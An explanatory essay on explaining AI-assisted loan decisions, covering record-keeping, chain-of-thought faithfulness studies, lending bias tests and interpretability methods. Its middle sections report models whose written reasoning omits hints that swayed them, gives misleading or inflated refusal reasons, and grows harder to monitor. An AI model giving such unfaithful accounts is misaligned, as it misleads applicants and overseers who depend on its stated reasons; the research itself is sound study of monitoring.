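A short, readable model may still get its inputs from systems that nobody can read. *Hidden in the Reasons* (Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) cites figures showing that 38% of US mortgage lenders used AI in 2024. Of those lenders, 63% relied on outside companies' products for tasks such as sorting documents, underwriting and scoring risk.

Suppose the bank adds two features to its scorecard, a rating of financial stability that it buys from a data company and the applicant's monthly income before tax, which a language model reads from her payslips. An applicant is using 50% of her credit limit, has missed one payment and has a five-year-old account, so she gets 20 + 20 + 15 = 55 points for her credit record. The rest of the decision looks like this:

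| Step | Result | What would have got her the loan |
|---|---|---|
| The data company's black box rates her stability | 41 out of 100, worth 0 points | a rating of 50 or more, worth 15 points |
| The language model reads her payslips | $2,400 a month, worth 5 points | $3,000 or more, worth 15 points |
| The scorecard adds up the points | 60 points | 10 more points |
| Managers set the pass mark | 70, raised from 60 last month | last month's pass mark |
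| A loan officer can approve anyone up to 10 points short | he lets the refusal stand | an override |

The scorecard is still a clear box, and its account of the decision is exact. She lost 15 points on stability and 10 on income compared with an applicant who has full points on the two new features. But the language model used her take-home pay instead of her income before tax, which is $3,200. With the right figure, she would have had 70 points and passed.

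If the refusal letter says only "insufficient income", the applicant may assume that the bank wants people who earn more than she does. If it says "monthly income of $2,400", she can see the mistake. Printing the scorecard's inputs therefore makes some errors from earlier steps easy to dispute. It doesn't help with the stability rating, because she can't tell whether 41 is right. Lipton makes the same point about models in general, calling a model decomposable only if its inputs are individually interpretable.

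The last two steps also need explaining. The scorecard doesn't show why the managers raised the pass mark, or why the officer approved another applicant who was 10 points short. An applicant who suspects discrimination may care more about the officer's overrides than about the points.

Small error rates add up in a chain. If each of five steps independently goes wrong in 2% of cases, about 10% of decisions contain at least one error. Some of these errors won't change the result, but tests of the scorecard alone would miss most of them.

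### Reconstructing a decision from records

It is useful to distinguish explaining how a model turns inputs into outputs from reconstructing what happened in one case. Reconstructing a bank's decision means establishing which data and models the bank used, what each step produced and who was responsible. AEPROSER, the Spanish outsourcing association, calls this "reconstructibility" in its *Response to Consultation* to the Financial Stability Board, an international group of financial authorities. The association wants banks to preserve the links between data, models, outputs, the actions of human overseers and the people accountable, but it offers no test of whether this works.

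To reconstruct the applicant's refusal, the bank would need to have kept:

- her application and payslips exactly as it received them
- the stability rating, its date and the version of the model that produced it
- the language model's version, settings, instructions and full output
- the scorecard and pass mark in force that day, and the name of whoever approved them
- what the loan officer saw on his screen, what he decided, and his reason

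An investigator with these records can compare the payslip with the language model's output, replace $2,400 with $3,200 and add up the points again. This proves that the misreading decided the case, even if nobody knows why the model made it. If the bank had not kept the output, a perfect explanation of how the model reads payslips would not show that it had misread hers.

The bank should store the system's original output because it can't rely on reproducing it later. The supplier may have replaced the model, and even the same version may give a different result. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) ran two language models repeatedly on the same cases and got inconsistent answers to some of them. Agarwal and colleagues avoided this problem by running models on their own hardware and having them always choose the most likely next word. A bank that uses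 an outside service may not have that much control.

Records also don't cover what happens inside an outside supplier's system. Rystrøm and colleagues point out that an organization that builds on another company's general-purpose model may be unable to tell whether a discriminatory result comes from the training data, the model's design or its own instructions. The bank could rule out its own instructions as the cause by changing them and running the case again, but it would need the supplier's help to investigate the training data and the model's design.

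The records contain payslips and other private documents, and the bank has to protect them for as long as an applicant can bring a complaint. It could store only the extracted figures, but then nobody could prove that the model had extracted a wrong figure.

### What a language model writes about its reasons

Language models often write out their reasoning before they answer, which researchers call a chain of thought. If this text showed what produced the answer, the bank could file it as an explanation. According to *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026), a faithful account must meet several conditions, including that the written steps affect the answer and that the text discloses every critical cause.

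In 2025 researchers at Anthropic tested the second of these conditions by adding hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that favoured one option. In the cases where the hint changed the model's answer, they counted how often the written reasoning mentioned it. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) summarizes the results as 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer, so more detailed reasoning is not necessarily more faithful.

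Young ran similar tests on 12 models that anyone can download, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The reasoning acknowledged the hint in 39.7% to 89.9% of cases, depending on the model. How developers trained a model mattered more than its size. The measurements are rough because three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

The results also depend on which text people read. A simple keyword count found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of the models' preliminary reasoning but only about 28.6% of their final answers. A bank that gives customers or staff only the final answer would therefore hide an influence that its logs may show. Even the preliminary text may not show how the model reached its answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) cites research on models that settle on an answer early and then keep producing reasoning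 that no longer affects it.

Hint tests have a weakness that grows as models improve. They work only if the hint changes the answer, and newer models fall for hints less often. Mayne and colleagues therefore ask whether an explanation helps someone predict what the model will do in similar cases. Their test has four steps:

1. A language model judges a case, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explains its answer.
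2. The researchers find a real case in the same dataset that differs in at most two features.
3. Another model predicts the first model's answer to the new case, once without the explanation and once with it.
4. The first model answers the new case, which shows whether the predictions were right.

They report the improvement as a share of the largest improvement possible:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

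For example, if predictions are right 70% of the time without explanations and 79% with them, the gain is 0.09/0.30 = 30%.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of cases from seven datasets, including health, income and staff turnover. Every model's explanations helped predict its behavior, with gains of 11% to 37%. They also helped slightly more than explanations that a different model had written for the same answer, so the models seem to have some information about themselves that other models lack. Other language models made the predictions, not people, but *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) also tested human users, and Mayne and colleagues describe its results as positive.

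These results suggest that a language model's explanations have some value, but the evidence is too weak for a bank to rely on in a single case. Between 5% and 15% of the explanations misled every predictor. In one case, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had to choose between staying on course, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It stayed on course, citing the principle that it should not take active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved. Mayne and colleagues warn that because their measure is an average, it may not give enough assurance where every case matters.

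### Stated reasons in lending

Agarwal and colleagues tested four small language models as mortgage underwriters. They gave the models 8,373 real applications from US neighbourhoods with large Black, Hispanic or Asian populations, and an altered version of each. The altered version had the same income, debts and loan, but described a mostly white neighbourhood with a similar income level in the same metropolitan area. Three of the four models refused the original version significantly more often in most comparisons. The largest gap was for Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York, where one model refused 54.7% of the original versions and 34.0% of the altered ones.

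The models had to choose reasons from the nine standard codes that US mortgage lenders report, such as high debt, poor credit history or insufficient collateral. None of the codes refers to the neighbourhood, so a model whose answer depended on it could at best choose "other", and someone reading the codes would see nothing unusual. The list also included employment history and credit history, although the applications contained no information about either.

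The fourth model made almost the same decisions for both versions. But when it refused both, it usually gave more reasons for the version in the minority neighbourhood, so that applicant would have had more problems to fix before reapplying. An audit of refusal rates alone would have missed this. These models are much smaller than the best ones available, and the study doesn't show that any lender uses them to make decisions. A lender using a larger model could still run the same test.

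Stated reasons can also exaggerate an influence. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) compared the importance models gave each feature in their written assessments of credit cases with the weights that best fitted their decisions. Claude described being a foreign worker as highly important in 56.8% of cases. But the fitted weights showed that the models relied on protected characteristics less than the organization they were meant to imitate, so an auditor who trusted the written assessments would have looked for discrimination in the wrong place.

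### Research on the inner workings of neural networks

If a model's own account of how it reached an answer is unreliable, researchers can try to examine the calculation itself. As a network processes text, each layer produces long lists of numbers called activations. The hard part is finding out what these numbers represent and how they lead to the answer.

*Circuit Tracing* describes a method that Anthropic introduced in 2025. Researchers train a more interpretable component to imitate parts of a network, substitute it for those parts, and graph the steps that lead to a particular output. In one example, Anthropic studied how Claude adds 36 and 59. One path through the network estimated the total while another worked out the last digit. When asked how it got the answer, Claude described the school method of carrying the one, which is a correct way to add the numbers but not the one the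 network had used.

The method has serious limits. Anthropic's researchers said in a companion paper that their graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their summary, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, adds that even on short prompts the method captures only a fraction of the total computation. Understanding the results took a few hours of human work for a prompt of only tens of words, while a mortgage file can run to hundreds of pages. The replacement component is also a kind of surrogate, so some of what the researchers see may come from their tools and not from the original network.

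A newer method, the natural language autoencoder, needs much less interpretation by people. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) describes its two parts. One language model turns an activation into a written description, and a second model tries to recover the activation from that description alone. If h is the original list of numbers and ĥ is the reconstruction, training makes

‖h − ĥ‖²

as small as possible. A description that leaves out important information makes the reconstruction worse, so in principle the pair learns to put that information into words. The descriptions are readable, and they can mention things that researchers had not thought to look for. Anthropic's developers found them informative on three of its models, including Claude Opus 4.6.

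However, the descriptions also make false claims about the text the model has read, and longer training does not make these less frequent. The formula may be partly responsible, because it rewards accurate reconstruction and does not separately penalize false sentences. A description could get the employer's name wrong and still lead to nearly the right numbers. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) makes a broader criticism in its title. For example, knowing that an activation contains "take-home pay" would not tell the bank why the model used that figure instead of income before tax.

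*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) tested whether the descriptions can reveal that a hint misled a model, or that the model made something up without saying so. The improved version in the paper did better on these tests and produced fewer false claims. All the scores rose early in training, but some could fall again if training went on too long. A bank would therefore have to test the explanation tool on known failures before using it to look for unknown ones.

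Information inside a network also doesn't always reach its output. Konrad and colleagues cite a clinical study that found a gap of 53 percentage points between how well researchers could detect hazards from a model's activations and how well the model's answers dealt with them. A hospital might use this by building an alarm that reads the activations directly. But finding the right information inside a model doesn't show that the model used it.

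The interpretability teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic have become less ambitious about explaining whole models. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved from trying to reverse-engineer networks to solving specific safety problems. Lindsey (2026) describes a similar change at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*. The team there had aimed to understand the mechanisms of neural networks fully, but now concentrates on work that could help with safety within 18 months, such as finding the causes of unwanted behaviour.

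One reason for the change is that written reasoning is becoming less informative. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning, and that OpenAI found the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. An Anthropic paper from July 2026, listed in RSS Parrot's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, found that Claude can report on only a small set of its internal representations, and that much more of its processing is automatic. Asking the model better questions may therefore never reveal most of what it computes.

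### Which limits can better methods remove?

Some limits on explanation would remain even with perfect tools. A model that uses only 20 yes-or-no features can distinguish about a million kinds of applicant. Each kind can be approved or refused, so there are roughly 10^315,653 possible rules. A page of 3,000 characters, with 100 symbols to choose from, can describe at most 10^6,000 of them, so nearly all the possible rules have no complete explanation that fits on a page.

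Every short explanation of a model must leave something out unless the model is simple in some way that people have yet to find. This does not show that any particular model is impossible to explain, because trained models are much more regular than a rule picked at random.

Perfect tools also couldn't recover information that nobody kept, such as the officer's reason for an override. If a language model chose between two readings of a payslip partly at random, there would be no further reason why this applicant got the wrong one.

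Present methods take hours of work per prompt, miss parts of the calculation and produce some false descriptions. Bazzani and Mossing's improvements suggest that these limits may shrink. Written reasoning may improve too, since Mayne and colleagues found signs that the later stages of training make explanations more faithful. But the figures for Mythos 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra suggest the opposite, and explanation methods are not guaranteed to catch up with the models.

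A contract or a court order could end the data company's secrecy about its stability rating, so that secrecy is neither kind of limit. But what the company disclosed might still be too complex for the bank to understand.

### Clear boxes around an opaque part

A bank doesn't have to explain how a language model reads a payslip if it can check the result. It can have the model copy out the line it used, and have an ordinary program confirm that the line appears in the document and is labeled "gross pay". It can also show the applicant the extracted figures, including the $2,400 she would have noticed was wrong, and ask her to correct them before the scorecard runs.

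The bank should also restrict what the model receives and what it can return. Agarwal and colleagues told their models to ignore the neighbourhood, and even that discriminating by neighbourhood would be illegal, but these instructions did not reliably reduce the gaps and sometimes widened them. If the model receives only the payslip and can return only an income figure, the only neighbourhood data it has is any address on the payslip. Any remaining bias would appear as a wrong income figure, which someone can check against the payslip.

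Leonelli proposes a more elaborate version for deciding who is eligible for benefits. A language model reads the claimant's documents and suggests values for items such as income, employment status and residency. A Bayesian network then uses these values to make the assessment. The network is a diagram of how the items depend on one another, with a probability for each link. If the suggested values are inconsistent, the network prompts the language model to check the documents again. Officials can change the network only through an authorized procedure, and a claimant can challenge a particular link in it.

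This would let people inspect the reasoning after the reading step. But Leonelli acknowledges that turning ordinary language into the network's fixed categories is an unsolved problem, and the design is untested. A consistency check would probably miss the payslip error, because $2,400 is a plausible income. The design also uses a language model to write up the result, which could introduce an unfaithful explanation. Printing the network's figures next to the text would let people check it.

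These precautions don't work for the stability rating, because there is no document to compare it with, but the bank can still limit its effect. Since the rating is worth either 0 or 15 points and the pass mark is 70, anyone with at least 70 points from the other features passes whatever the rating is, and anyone with fewer than 55 fails. Only applicants with 55 to 69 points depend on the black box, and the bank could have a person review those cases without seeing the rating. The refused applicant was in this group, with 60 points before the rating was added. If her income had been recorded correctly, she would have had 70 and passed whatever her rating was.
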